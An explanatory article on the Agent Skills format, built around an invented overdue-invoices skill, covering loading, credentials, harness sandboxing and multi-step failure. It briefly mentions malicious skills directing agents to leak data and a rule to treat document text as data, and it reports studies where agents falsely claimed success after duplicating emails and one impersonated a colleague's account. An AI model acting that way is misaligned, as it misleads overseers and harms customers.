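# Agent Skills and the Risks of Giving Them Credentials

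## What an agent skill is and where the format came from

An agent skill is a folder of files that an AI agent opens when a task calls for it. Every skill contains a text file named SKILL.md, which holds instructions in ordinary language. The author may add scripts (short programs), reference documents and templates. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025, and a year later more than 70 products supported it, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. People write skills to give an agent the kind of working knowledge a new employee picks up in the first few weeks. But an agent that follows a skill often has access to files and accounts, so a bad skill can do much more damage than a bad manual.

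### A folder for chasing unpaid invoices

Suppose a small company wants an agent to chase customers who pay late. General knowledge gets the agent only part of the way. It can write a polite reminder, but it has no means of knowing that this company waits a week before sending one, or that a customer who disputes a bill should hear from a person. So someone in the accounts department writes the rules down once, in a folder with the name "overdue-invoices". The folder is an invention for the sake of example, but its layout follows Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official description of the format:

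```
overdue-invoices/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/
│   └── list_overdue.py
├── references/
│   ├── reminder-policy.md
│   └── services.md
└── assets/
    └── reminder-email.md
```

SKILL.md begins with the frontmatter, a short block of labelled fields that includes the skill's name (which must match the folder's) and a description of when to use it. The instructions follow. The script list_overdue.py compares each invoice's due date with today's date and prints the late ones, which ordinary code does more cheaply and reliably than a language model. The file reminder-policy.md sets out when to send a first reminder, when to send a firmer one and when to pass the matter to a person. The file services.md records that invoices are in the accounting service, contact details are in the customer database and outgoing mail is in the company's email account. The file reminder-email.md is a template with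 gaps for the customer's name, the amount and the date.

Only SKILL.md is required, and most skills are small. *SkillsBench* (Xiangyi Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much skills help agents, examined about 767,000 skill folders. The median SKILL.md was 4.8 kilobytes, perhaps two pages of text. The median folder was 7.2 kilobytes, although the largest exceeded 1.6 gigabytes.

A skill is usually compared to an onboarding guide for a new hire, a comparison that comes from Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the engineering post that accompanied the launch. Anthropic's current documentation, *Extend Claude with skills*, is more practical and suggests writing a skill when you notice that you keep pasting the same instructions into the chat.

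### The agent that reads it

A skill folder needs an agent to use it. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) shortens this to "tools in a loop" in *Claude Skills are awesome, maybe a bigger deal than MCP*. Li and colleagues distinguish skills from model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and from tools that can run alone.

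The model only produces text. A program around it, the harness, supplies its tools, carries out its actions and loads its skills. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI are harnesses. When a clerk asks which customers are overdue this month, the model writes a tool call, a structured request such as "run list_overdue.py". The harness runs the script and adds the output to the model's input, and the model then writes another tool call or an answer.

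The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time, and it has a maximum length. Engineers measure it in tokens, fragments that average roughly four characters. The median SKILL.md in the sample from Li and colleagues is about 1,200 tokens long. One file of that size takes up little of the window, but hundreds at once would take up a lot of it, so the harness loads skills in stages and leaves most of their text on disk until a task needs it.

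Skills depend on the agent having a file system and being able to execute commands, as Willison stressed on the day of the launch. He thought Claude Code was badly named because it looks like a programming aid but can automate anything a person could do by typing commands into a computer.

The invoices, however, sit on an outside company's servers. An agent can reach them through a script or through an MCP server, a program that offers the service's functions to agents using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Pedro Rodrigues, an engineer at the database company Supabase, argued in a 2026 conference talk that MCP servers and skills, which people sometimes treat as rivals, complement each other. In Agentic AI Foundation's *A deep dive into the keynote by Pedro Rodrigues*, he describes them as "the two halves of a working agent": the server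 lets the agent act, and the skill supplies the knowledge to act well. In the invoice example, an MCP server for the accounting service might let the agent list invoices, add notes to them and mark them as paid, while the skill's instructions cover when to do each.

The accounting service requires a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves a request is authorised. (A token here is a string of characters that a service issues in place of a password, not the unit used to measure text.) Each credential has a scope, the set of operations that it permits. A token whose scope is "read invoices" only lets the agent find out who owes money, but if the scope also covers editing, the agent can cancel a debt or change the bank details on a bill.

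None of this access needs to be in the skill folder, and normally it should not be. Andrea Griffiths (2026) points out in *Build once, run on any agent*, on GitHub's blog, that the files can move between agents, while tools and permissions remain specific to the host program. Angie Jones (2026) notes in passing in *Agent Skills* that an agent with a good skill "still needs the right access and capabilities". The specification defines six frontmatter fields, none of them for credentials. The nearest is "allowed-tools", a list of tools that the agent may use without asking again. The specification marks this field as experimental, with support that varies between agents. So someone writing a skill generally does not know what the agent using it will be able to access. The same overdue-invoices folder could run with a read-only token in one office and an administrator's password in another.

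A skill is useful because it directs an agent that can act, and it is dangerous for the same reason. Without credentials, overdue-invoices is only a set of written instructions about late payment. With them, whoever wrote or last edited the folder can influence what happens to the company's invoices and what its customers receive by email. Anthropic acknowledged this from the start. Its engineering post warned that a malicious skill could direct Claude to leak data or take actions the user never intended, and its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Skills*, told users to keep to trusted sources because the feature lets Claude execute code. That advice is sensible, but it leaves open the harder question of how far a company can limit the damage a skill might do without losing the work it wanted done.

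### From one company's product to a shared standard

Skills began as a by-product of a prototype that Barry Zhang, one of the Anthropic engineers behind them, built to show that Claude Code could do general work as well as programming. According to a remark that Willison (2025) recorded, the idea came once the team saw that "bash + filesystem were all we needed" (bash is a program for typing commands to a computer). Anthropic later said that Claude Code handled general office work well but often lacked information about the particular steps that a job inside a real company involves. Anthropic was using skills before it announced them. In September 2025 Claude gained the ability to create documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which Willison found consisted entirely of skills.

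The public launch came on 16 October 2025. Developers had long been putting extra instructions in a text file and telling an agent to read it first. Anthropic added a fixed layout and a harness that looks through the descriptions by itself, so nobody has to point the agent to the right file. Some people objected that this was hardly a feature, and they had a point, but Willison thought the simplicity was the attraction. He noticed that it also meant nothing tied a skill to Claude, so a user could direct a competitor's agent to the same folder and it would work. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), within weeks developers had published thousands of skills on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and had written loaders for Codex, Cursor and OpenCode.

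On 18 December 2025 Anthropic published the format as an open standard, with its own website and GitHub organisation. A day later Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the specification "deliciously tiny" and also "quite heavily under-specified". His examples were the experimental list of allowed tools and a metadata field that each product may fill as it likes. He also noted that OpenAI was missing from the list of adopters. The next day, OpenAI added skills to the documentation of Codex, its coding agent.

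On 22 October 2026, Anthropic gave the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that Anthropic had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block in December 2025. Anthropic transferred the name, logo, GitHub organisation and web domain. Anyone may use the standard or contribute to it without joining the foundation. The foundation already hosted MCP, which Anthropic had donated earlier. On 22 October, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it was also taking in OpenSandbox, a system from Alibaba for running agents in isolation.

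Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies now maintain the format, in principle as individuals rather than for their employers. Anthropic still has influence, since one of the two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra, works there and the other, Mahesh Murag, co-wrote the company's original engineering post.

The specification still had no version number when it passed to its new maintainers, according to KIberblick's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026), a report on a German news site. Anthropic proposed that the project begin with versioned releases, a formal procedure for changes, and security guidance for people who write and install skills. The security guidance was still only planned a year after the launch, although people had already installed skills a great many times.

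### How many skills there are

At the transfer, Anthropic said that more than 70 agent platforms had integrated the format, and that people had published 1 million skills and installed skills nearly 280 million times. Jones, who helps run the foundation, traces the last two figures to skills.sh, a skill registry (a public site where people find and install skills). The software company Vercel owns skills.sh, so those figures are its counts of activity on its own site.

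That registry has grown very fast. In February 2026, Vercel's *skills night 69000 ways agents are getting smarter* reported 69,000 skills and 2 million installations. The registry reached one million skills within seven months of opening, and its front page, Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*, now lists 1,522,971.

Installations are heavily concentrated in a few skills, however. *Vercel counts a million skills in seven months* (2026), a review of Vercel's own market report by the API catalogue APIs.io, reports that the 375 most popular skills account for 62% of all installations, and the top 1.2% account for 94%. Nearly half of all skills have exactly one installation, which may often be the author testing the skill. Using round figures of 1 million skills and 280 million installations, skills below the top 1.2% average about 17 installations each. A determined team could read the top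 375 skills one by one, but nobody is going to read the other million that way.

SkillsBench reports a larger count, 2,014,000 skills in the spring of 2026, up from about 37,000 in a January snapshot. Li and colleagues added 234,896 skills from GitHub and similar direct sources, 1,773,213 from marketplaces and 5,891 from partners. They removed duplicates within each of these sources but not between them, so a skill that appears both on GitHub and in a marketplace is counted twice. If the sources overlap at all, the number of distinct skills is lower than the total.

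It is hard to say how much lower. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a study of risky skills, offers a partial check. It collected 224,270 skills from two marketplaces up to 20 March 2026, then removed copies that appeared on both, very short files, and files in languages other than English. That left 175,891, a drop of 22%. Duplicates explain only part of the drop, but the overlap between a marketplace and GitHub could be a good deal larger than the overlap between two marketplaces. Li and colleagues also could download only 767,430 of their two million records, because the rest had been deleted or made private, had no source to copy, or failed to download. The number of distinct public skills that someone could have installed that spring was probably well under two million.

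These counts also leave out skills that are never published. Jones reports that Block's engineers share hundreds of them through an internal marketplace, for jobs such as reviewing code and responding to outages. At the marketing company Brainlabs, employees submit skills through the note-taking service Notion, and a person reviews each one before it goes out to colleagues' agents. The overdue-invoices folder would most likely be private too, since its rules are of little use outside the company.

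## How an agent finds, loads and runs a skill

When an agent starts, the harness gives the model only the name and description of each skill. This is the first stage of what engineers call progressive disclosure. It lets an agent have dozens of skills available with only a few pages of text in the model's context, but the model then decides whether to open a skill based on just a sentence or two.

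### The header of SKILL.md

The frontmatter uses YAML, a plain-text notation for labelled values. Agent Skills requires two fields, the name and the description. A name can have up to 64 characters and can contain only lowercase letters, digits and hyphens. It cannot begin or end with a hyphen or contain two hyphens in a row. A description can have up to 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it.

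The other four fields are optional. "license" gives the terms of use, "compatibility" has up to 500 characters on what the skill needs in order to run (internet access, say), "metadata" holds any extra labels, and the fourth is the experimental "allowed-tools" list. Few authors bother with them. *From Registry to Repository* (2026), a study of how people write and maintain skills, found these optional fields in only 3–16% of skills. A valid header for overdue-invoices can do without them:

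```
---
name: overdue-invoices
description: Finds customer invoices past their due date and drafts payment reminders that follow company policy. Use when the user asks about late payers, unpaid or overdue invoices, or payment reminders.
---
```

The description is 192 characters long, or roughly 50 tokens. It includes the second sentence because a clerk may never use the word "overdue" and may instead type "who's late paying us?", which is much closer to "late payers".

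Some products enforce the rules more strictly than others. Claude Code makes every field optional and uses the folder's name and the first paragraph of the instructions to fill in whatever is missing. It also accepts about a dozen extra fields of its own, but Anthropic warns that claude.ai and the Claude API reject any upload that contains one.

### Three stages of loading

At startup, the harness looks for skills in a few fixed places. Claude Code checks a folder in the user's home directory, another in the current project and any skills the organisation manages centrally. If skills share a name, the organisation's copy overrides the user's, which overrides the project's. The harness then adds each skill's name and description to the system prompt, the standing text that comes before the conversation. Agent Skills gives a figure of about 100 tokens per skill for this.

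Suppose the clerk now asks which customers are late this month. The model finds a match in the list and calls a tool to read SKILL.md, and the harness returns the entire body. Agent Skills recommends keeping this under 5,000 tokens and 500 lines. For models that can't read files, Agent Skills suggests that the harness provide a special tool that returns the text.

The agent uses the skill's other files last, and only if the task requires them. Suppose SKILL.md has instructions to run list_overdue.py first and to read reminder-policy.md before drafting any reminder. If the clerk only wants the list, the agent has no reason to open the policy or the email template.

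Anthropic's skill for PDF files works this way. It has a SKILL.md, a general reference.md and a forms.md on filling in forms. In Anthropic's example, Claude reads SKILL.md, then forms.md, and does the task without loading reference.md. Anthropic's platform documentation describes a similar skill, but the request is to extract a PDF's text and summarise it. Claude needs only SKILL.md for this, so it doesn't read the form guide.

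A skill's text stays in the context window after the job is done, and in Claude Code it stays for the rest of the session. If the conversation outgrows the window, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary and puts back the first 5,000 tokens of each skill it has used, starting with the most recent, up to 25,000 tokens in all. If the rule about disputed bills is at the end of a very long SKILL.md, the agent could stop following it after the conversation is summarized.

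### What the stages save

If an office has 50 skills, their names and descriptions take up 5,000 tokens at 100 tokens per skill. Loading every SKILL.md would take 250,000 tokens, 50 times as many, if each file were the recommended maximum of 5,000 tokens.

That comparison exaggerates the saving, because most skills are much shorter. Li and colleagues measured a median of about 1,200 tokens, so 50 bodies of that length would take about 60,000. The mean gives a better estimate of the total, because a few long files add a lot to it. Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026), in a data-driven analysis also titled *Agent Skills*, found a median of 1,414 tokens and a mean of 1,895. Fifty skills of mean length would take about 95,000 tokens, so the saving is nearer to twentyfold than fiftyfold.

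The model receives the 5,000-token list again at every step of its loop. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) gave agents 1,000 irrelevant skills on top of the ones they needed. Reading the list once took about 36,000 tokens, but the average run went from 485,000 input tokens to 1.95 million, an increase equal to about forty readings.

Anthropic and OpenAI both cap the length of the skill list, at 1% of the context window in Claude Code and roughly 2% in Codex, according to OpenAI's Codex documentation. Fitting 50 descriptions of 100 tokens each therefore requires a window of at least 500,000 tokens in Claude Code, or about 250,000 in Codex. When the list is too long, Claude Code keeps all the names but drops descriptions, starting with the skills that the user invokes least. This is reasonable, but a skill that someone needs only once a quarter can lose its description,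 which makes the model less likely to find it and so reduces its use further. Codex shortens descriptions first, and with a very large collection it leaves some skills off the list and shows a warning.

### Running a script without reading it

To follow reminder-policy.md, the model needs the file's text in its context window. It can run list_overdue.py just by writing a command. The script's output then goes into the context window, but its code doesn't have to.

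Using a script can greatly reduce the number of tokens an agent has to read. Suppose the 1,000-token script checks an export of 400 invoices at 30 tokens each. If nine are late, it prints nine lines, or about 270 tokens. Without the script, the agent might have to read all 12,000 tokens of invoices and compare the dates itself.

A model checking 400 dates itself might also skip a line or get a date wrong, whereas a ready-made script produces the same list from the same data every time. A model that writes a new script for each request can be inconsistent too. It might count invoices due that day as late on Monday but not on Tuesday. A ready-made script makes only its own step consistent, because the model still determines whether the script runs and how its result is used.

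Sometimes an agent needs to read a script's code, for example to explain to a customer how the company calculates a due date. Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* therefore advises authors to state whether the agent should run a script or read it. Running is the usual choice, but an agent that runs a script without reading it cannot notice that the code does something other than what SKILL.md describes.

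In Claude Code, a skill can also run commands without the model deciding to run them. An author can mark a command inside SKILL.md, and Claude Code runs it and puts its output in the text before the model sees the text. A skill could use this to insert this morning's late invoices, but it also means that loading the skill is enough to run code. An administrator can switch the feature off for skills that users or projects supply, and it does not work in claude.ai chat or through the API.

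### Where loading fails

The specification gives "Helps with PDFs" as an example of a poor description. "Helps with invoices" would be just as poor, since it fits a request to issue, correct or file an invoice. *SkillReducer* (2026), a study of how to shorten skills, examined 55,315 skills from GitHub and found that 26.4% had no description and that 44.1% had either none or one of fewer than 20 tokens. This is hard to reconcile with *From Registry to Repository*, where at least 99% of skills met the specification's basic rules for descriptions. The results may differ because the two studies drew on different collections, but the true share of skills without a description remains quite uncertain.

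The effect of a vague description is clearer. *SkillSeam* (2026), a paper on auditing skill collections, took descriptions that gave yes-or-no conditions for using a skill and made them vague. Conflicts over which skill applied rose from 3 of 32 tasks to 30, and the agent loaded 3.7 times as much skill text. Accuracy fell by only 3.1 percentage points, so checking only the answers would have missed most of the problem.

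If a typing error makes a skill's YAML malformed, Claude Code loads the instructions with empty metadata. The user can still call the skill by name, but the model has no description to match against a request.

An agent may not open a skill even when the skill is well described. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports a test in which a coding agent had a skill with documentation for Next.js, Vercel's web framework. The agent never invoked the skill in 56% of cases. Explicitly telling it to use the skill raised the rate of use above 95%.

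How often an agent opens the right skill depends on both the model and the harness. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu et al., 2026) tested eight models on 177 tasks, each with a relevant skill available. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 and two Claude models opened the right skill at least 94% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 did so about a third of the time. In Codex, those same three opened it 65–71% of the time. A company that tests its skills in one harness should not assume that agents will open them as reliably in another.

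Agents open fewer of the skills they need when more irrelevant ones are available. Liu and colleagues tested three open-weight models on 82 tasks from SkillsBench, changing only the number of irrelevant skills. The agents opened 73.6% of the relevant skills when there were no irrelevant ones, 53.3% when there were 100, and 27.4% when there were 1,000, which is far more than most offices will have. The share of runs in which they opened no skill at all rose from 9.3% with no irrelevant skills to 51.6% with 1,000. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar drop on a smaller set of tasks.

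The content of the list matters more than its length. In a follow-up on ten tasks with 1,000 irrelevant skills, Liu and colleagues replaced the irrelevant descriptions with placeholders of about the same length, and the share of relevant skills opened rose from 18.3% to 63.3%. GLM-5 picked out 82.5% of the relevant skills when its only job was to choose, but opened only 20.9% while working on the tasks. Agents seem to have trouble choosing a skill in the middle of a task when many plausible descriptions are in view.

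One remedy is to add a separate step in which a model picks up to five skills before the agent begins. With 100 irrelevant skills present, this raised the share of relevant skills opened from 53.3% to 73.0%. The extra step adds some seconds of delay, and the agent cannot use a skill that the model left out, even if the need becomes obvious later.

Missed skills are easy to overlook because a capable agent can often complete the task without them. In the main experiment, task success fell from 51.6% to 38.6%, a much smaller drop than the one in skill use. For overdue-invoices, a missed skill could be worse than an outright failure, because the agent would probably still write a courteous reminder and the clerk might not notice that it was going to a customer who had disputed the bill.

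Agents pick the wrong skill much less often than they pick none. When Han and colleagues put up to 30 skills in a library, wrong choices were rare and mostly involved broad, overlapping descriptions. But they filled the library at random, and a company is more likely to have similar skills. Its accounts department could easily have both overdue-invoices and a "payment-reminders" skill for subscriptions. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) tested the effect of such similarity. With 20 skills that did clearly different things, the model always chose correctly. When the library consisted of pairs with similar descriptions, such as one skill for sums and another for averages, accuracy fell by 18–30%. In the invoice example, the fix is to state in each description which customers the skill covers.

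An agent can also open a skill it doesn't need. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that were on a skill's topic but did not need its procedure, and the models that were best at using skills tended to be worse at leaving them unused. For skills with effects in the outside world, Anthropic suggests a Claude Code setting that stops the model from loading the skill on its own, so that it loads only when a user types its name. That would suit the overdue-invoices skill, because a passing question about a bill should not cause the agent to send reminders.

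In the last common failure, the agent opens the right skill but reads only part of its instructions. Anthropic advises authors to link every reference file directly from SKILL.md, because when one reference file points to another, Claude may preview only part of the second, perhaps its first 100 lines. If reminder-policy.md pointed to another file for disputed bills, the agent might miss a rule near the bottom of that file. Anthropic gives no figure for how often this happens, but following the advice takes almost no effort.

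### Where the skill runs

The same skill can do different things depending on where its scripts run. On the Claude API, a skill runs in an isolated container with no network access and cannot install extra software packages. On claude.ai, it may have full, partial or no network access, depending on user and administrator settings. In Claude Code, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer.

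OpenAI's Codex has more restrictive defaults than Claude Code. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands that Codex runs on a user's computer have no network access by default and can write only to the current workspace. Codex asks the user before it runs a command that needs the network. The cloud version has internet access during a setup phase to install software. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* says that access is then off by default while the agent works.

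| Where the skill runs | Default network access for its scripts | Could list_overdue.py fetch invoices itself? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude API | None | No, something outside the container must supply them |
| claude.ai | Depends on settings | Only if the settings allow that connection |
| Claude Code | Same as the user's other programs | Yes |
| Codex on the user's computer | Off | Only after approval or a change of settings |
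| Codex in the cloud | On during setup, off while the agent works | Only if someone enables access |

So a company could test overdue-invoices through the Claude API, find that it cannot contact anyone, and then install it in Claude Code, where it can. Custom skills do not synchronise between Claude's products, so the company would have to install it separately in each one. On claude.ai each team member uploads a personal copy, whereas everyone in an API workspace shares one. When someone changes the reminder policy, copies of the skill with the old policy may remain in several places.

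Other harnesses support only part of the format. *Building an internal agent* describes how engineers at Imprint, a financial technology company, added skills to their own harness. They put the list of descriptions in the system prompt and gave the agent a tool for loading SKILL.md. When the post was written, they had not yet built a way to load a skill's other files or an isolated environment for running its scripts. An agent in that harness could have read the main instructions of overdue-invoices, but it would have had to work without the policy file and compare the dates itself.

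## How a skill guides work across several outside services

In a harness that supports the whole format, the overdue-invoices skill can guide an agent through finding unpaid bills and sending reminders. The job uses an accounting service, a customer database, an email account and a team chat. In this company, none of them passes data to the others, so the agent has to transfer it. The skill therefore needs instructions for what to fetch, in what order, and what to keep for later.

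### Chasing late payers in six steps

Suppose the clerk types "chase the late payers" on a Monday morning, when 400 invoices are unpaid. The agent loads SKILL.md and works through these steps:

| Step | Input | Tool call | Result | What the next step receives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Read invoices | The clerk's request | Ask the accounting service for all unpaid invoices | An export of 400 invoices | The export file |
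| 2. Compute days overdue | The export file | Run list_overdue.py | Nine late invoices, with the days overdue for each | Eight invoices, because one is less than a week late |
| 3. Look up contacts | Eight customer numbers | Query the customer database | Eight names and addresses, and a note that one customer disputes the bill | Seven customers to remind |
| 4. Draft emails | Seven records, the policy and the template | Create drafts in the email account | Seven drafts | The drafts, for the clerk to read |
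| 5. Send | The clerk's approval | Send each approved draft | Seven confirmations | The outcome for each invoice |
| 6. Report | The outcomes for all nine late invoices | Post a message in the finance team's chat | One summary | Nothing, as the job is done |

Although the job is long, the model makes few of the decisions. The script does the date arithmetic, the policy file determines who gets a reminder, and the clerk decides whether the emails go out. Approval comes just before step 5 because the earlier steps are easy to undo, for example by deleting a bad draft, but the agent can't take back an email that a customer has read.

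### A published skill for the same job

Anthropic's *invoice-chase*, part of a plugin for small businesses, does nearly the same work. It reads overdue invoices from QuickBooks, Xero or another accounting service, drafts one email per customer, and waits for the owner to say "send these". It then reports what went out to the owner rather than to a team chat. It doesn't need a script like list_overdue.py because the accounting service's own report shows how late each invoice is.

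The biggest difference is that invoice-chase checks whether the customer has already paid. A payment can appear in a processor's records before anyone enters it in the books, so the skill has the agent search PayPal for payments from the past seven days and other processors for payments from the past fourteen. If the agent finds one, it marks the customer as possibly paid and doesn't draft a reminder. The overdue-invoices skill ought to have this step too, because without it a customer who paid on Friday could get a reminder on Monday even if every other step worked.

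Much of the file deals with exceptions of this kind. PayPal refuses searches that are too large, so the agent retries once with a three-day window. If that also fails, it skips the PayPal check and flags every customer for the owner to verify. Because of the seven-day limit, the agent would draft a reminder to someone who paid through PayPal ten days ago if the payment was still missing from the books.

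Each approval in invoice-chase covers one batch, and adding a customer or changing a draft requires a new approval. The skill also tells the agent to treat text in messages and documents as data and never as instructions. But these rules are only text, and a model could fail to follow them. A harness that blocks the send tool until a person clicks a button gives a firmer guarantee. The person may also stop approving batches later, since Anthropic's *Small Business* page says owners can let a workflow run on a schedule once they trust it.

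### Procedure from the skill, access from the connection

The invoice-chase skill can't reach QuickBooks by itself. If the owner hasn't connected any services, the agent can still follow the skill's instructions to ask for a spreadsheet of overdue invoices and return reminders for the owner to send. An agent with access but no skill can send reminders but lacks the company's rules for sending them.

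Anthropic's *Extending Claude’s capabilities with skills and MCP servers* (2025) divides instructions the same way. An MCP server's instructions should explain how to use its tools correctly, and a skill should explain how to use them for a particular process. If the two overlap, they can contradict each other. For example, if the server's instructions specify JSON (a data format for programs) and the skill specifies a table, Claude has to guess which to use. Keeping them separate also lets one skill use several servers and one server support many skills. Notion has separate skills for meeting preparation, research, capturing knowledge and turning specifications into plans, all using the same connection.

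Instead of using an MCP server, a script in the skill folder could call the accounting service's API, the interface through which programs send it requests. The script could fetch all 400 invoices and print only the nine late ones. Developers can test it like any other program. *SoK*, a survey of agent skills (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), warns that such code breaks when the API changes, and then the company has to repair it. The script also needs a credential and a network connection, so it can't run on the Claude API.

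The agent could instead use a command-line program that the clerk has already logged in to. Agentic Software Engineering's *Skills vs. MCP* points out that models can call up such a program's help text, so the skill can describe the program in very few tokens. This is convenient on one computer but awkward across an office, where every machine needs the program and a login.

With an MCP server, the harness gives the model a defined list of operations, and the definitions take up context from the start. Results usually come back through the context window too, so the model would have to read all 400 invoices unless the server or harness can save them to a file. But one team can maintain the connection for everyone. In *Skills, CLIs, and MCP*, Haldar recommends command-line programs for personal agents on machines the user controls and MCP for larger organisations that want central control.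 That seems right, though a company can also use both. For overdue-invoices, MCP servers could handle the services while list_overdue.py only compares dates.

### Several skills for one task

A large job may need more than one skill. In Anthropic's *How to install and use the Claude for Small Business plugin*, a skill named plan-payroll runs a cash forecast and then another skill, invoice-chase. Between the two steps, the owner looks at the forecast and decides whether to chase anyone for payment.

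A skill can also hold a small procedure that several workflows share. At Imprint, every Slack message from an agent was supposed to end with a link to the prompt behind it, but the format of the link kept changing. According to *Building an internal agent*, a shared skill made the format almost always consistent, without anyone having to add formatting rules to each workflow. The invoice company could do the same with a "team-chat" skill for step 6.

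People write skills separately, so their instructions can conflict when the model has to follow them together. The policy in overdue-invoices might call for a firm deadline in the second reminder while a "company-email" skill forbids pressing customers. *SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of combining skills on 164 programming problems. With four skills loaded, raising the total number of requirements from 20 to 140 cut success from 70.6% to 27.9%. In a separate test, success was 82.3% with a single skill and 75.8% with skills that merely repeated one another's requirements.

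The proposed remedy is to merge the skills in advance, removing repeats and deciding which rule takes precedence in each conflict. With 140 requirements, the merged version still succeeded 70.8% of the time. Few offices will load that many requirements at once, but someone should read the skills side by side before an agent uses them together.

Skills that run in sequence can also fail because one starts too early or picks up the wrong output. In *Where Natural Language Ends in Agents*, Shu, He and colleagues (2026) used a program, instead of the model, to control the sequence. The program starts a skill only when the ones it depends on have finished, and it inserts the named output into the next skill's input. In the runs they audited, every skill ran in the planned order. The gain in quality was less certain, because a language model judged the results better in every comparison but most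 of the differences were small enough to be chance. The program also cuts each inserted text at 6,000 characters, so nine late invoices would fit easily, but the full export would have to be passed as a file.

### Where the chain breaks

Suppose the agent writes a short program to send the seven emails, and the mail service rejects the fourth address. The first three customers have already received their reminders. If the agent corrects the address and reruns the whole program, those three get a second copy.

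Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, looked for this pattern in recorded runs from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. They found 1,897 blocks of code that had failed after making at least one change, and in 70.6% of them the agent issued the same changes again. Some repeats are harmless. They estimated from a sample checked against the apps' databases that 24.6% of recoveries did harm (plausible range 16% to 34%). Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something, and the rest deleted data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. Nearly all the confirmed cases came from a shopping app, so the rate for email could be quite different.

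The usual remedy is to save progress. A script can keep a file with one line per invoice, write "sending" before each email and change it to "sent" afterwards. A new run then skips every invoice marked "sent". An invoice still marked "sending" is harder to handle, because the request may have timed out before or after the mail service sent the email.

An agent that gets no confirmation after sending an email can check the Sent folder and try again if the email isn't there. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) tested how well this kind of recovery works in 25,930 simulated runs. When the action had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, the strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56% of runs, because they checked, found nothing and sent it again before the original arrived.

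More careful checking can't fully solve this. An agent can't tell a slow request from a lost one until the slow one arrives, so if it always resends lost emails, it will sometimes resend slow ones too. Waiting helps if the delay has a known limit. In Li's simulation, some requests took effect after 90 seconds and the Sent folder lagged by another 120, so an agent that waited three and a half minutes would have seen the email. Other requests took up to two hours. The agents' reports were also unreliable, since the agents claimed success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

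An idempotency key, which is an identifier sent with a request, works better. A service that has already handled that key returns the earlier result without acting again. When every service in the simulation accepted such keys, duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%. In a small pilot by Trofimov and Novikov, however, a weaker model often created a new key when it retried, and harm did not fall. For overdue-invoices, a script should therefore build the key from the invoice number and the reminder stage. A retry would then carry the same key, while next month's firmer reminder would get a new one. If the mail service doesn't accept keys, the agent should leave the doubtful email unsent and tell the clerk, because a late reminder does little harm.

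The same problem can occur outside email. The integration company Apideck warns in *Xero — Accounting API* that a request to create a batch of invoices can time out even though some or all of the invoices were created. It advises checking which invoices exist before trying again.

Sending something to the wrong recipient is more serious than sending it twice, because one customer may learn what another owes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

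The agent ignored on-screen evidence of its mistake, which is apparently common. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Telling the agent to double-check is therefore a weak remedy. A script should compare the customer number on the invoice with the one on the contact record and stop if they differ. The invoice-chase skill similarly flags any customer it has matched by name alone. The clerk should also see each customer's name and address together before approving the batch.

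The last weak point is that an API can change. If the accounting service renames its due-date field and rejects the old name, the agent gets an error message and may be able to correct the request. A script that treats a missing date as "not late" is worse, because it would print an empty list and the agent would tell the finance team that nobody owes anything. The script should stop when an expected field is missing, and someone should run it regularly on a few test invoices with known answers. These tests also catch fields that don't mean what they appear to. For example, a cancelled invoice in the payment service Airwallex still has the status "unpaid", according to invoice-chase.

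### What six steps do to reliability

If each of the six steps works 97% of the time, the chance that all six work is 0.97⁶, or about 83%. Something would go wrong on roughly one Monday in six. This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently, that they are equally reliable, and that nobody notices and repairs a failure.

Checks let an agent stop when it catches a failure or retry the failed step. Suppose a check after each step catches 80% of failures and never raises a false alarm. If the agent stops at the first failure it catches, it still finishes correctly 83% of the time, but it stops for help in about 14% of runs and finishes with an unnoticed error in 3%, down from 17%. If it can also retry a failed step once, that step's reliability rises from 97% to about 99.3%. Allowing a retry on every step except sending, where a retry is risky, raises the reliability of the whole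 chain to about 94%.

The weakest assumption is that steps fail independently. An expired login might cause several steps to fail in the same run, which would concentrate the failures in fewer runs and put the overall success rate above 83%. But if an early error makes later steps more likely to fail, those steps are no longer 97% reliable and the overall rate drops. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if steps failed independently.

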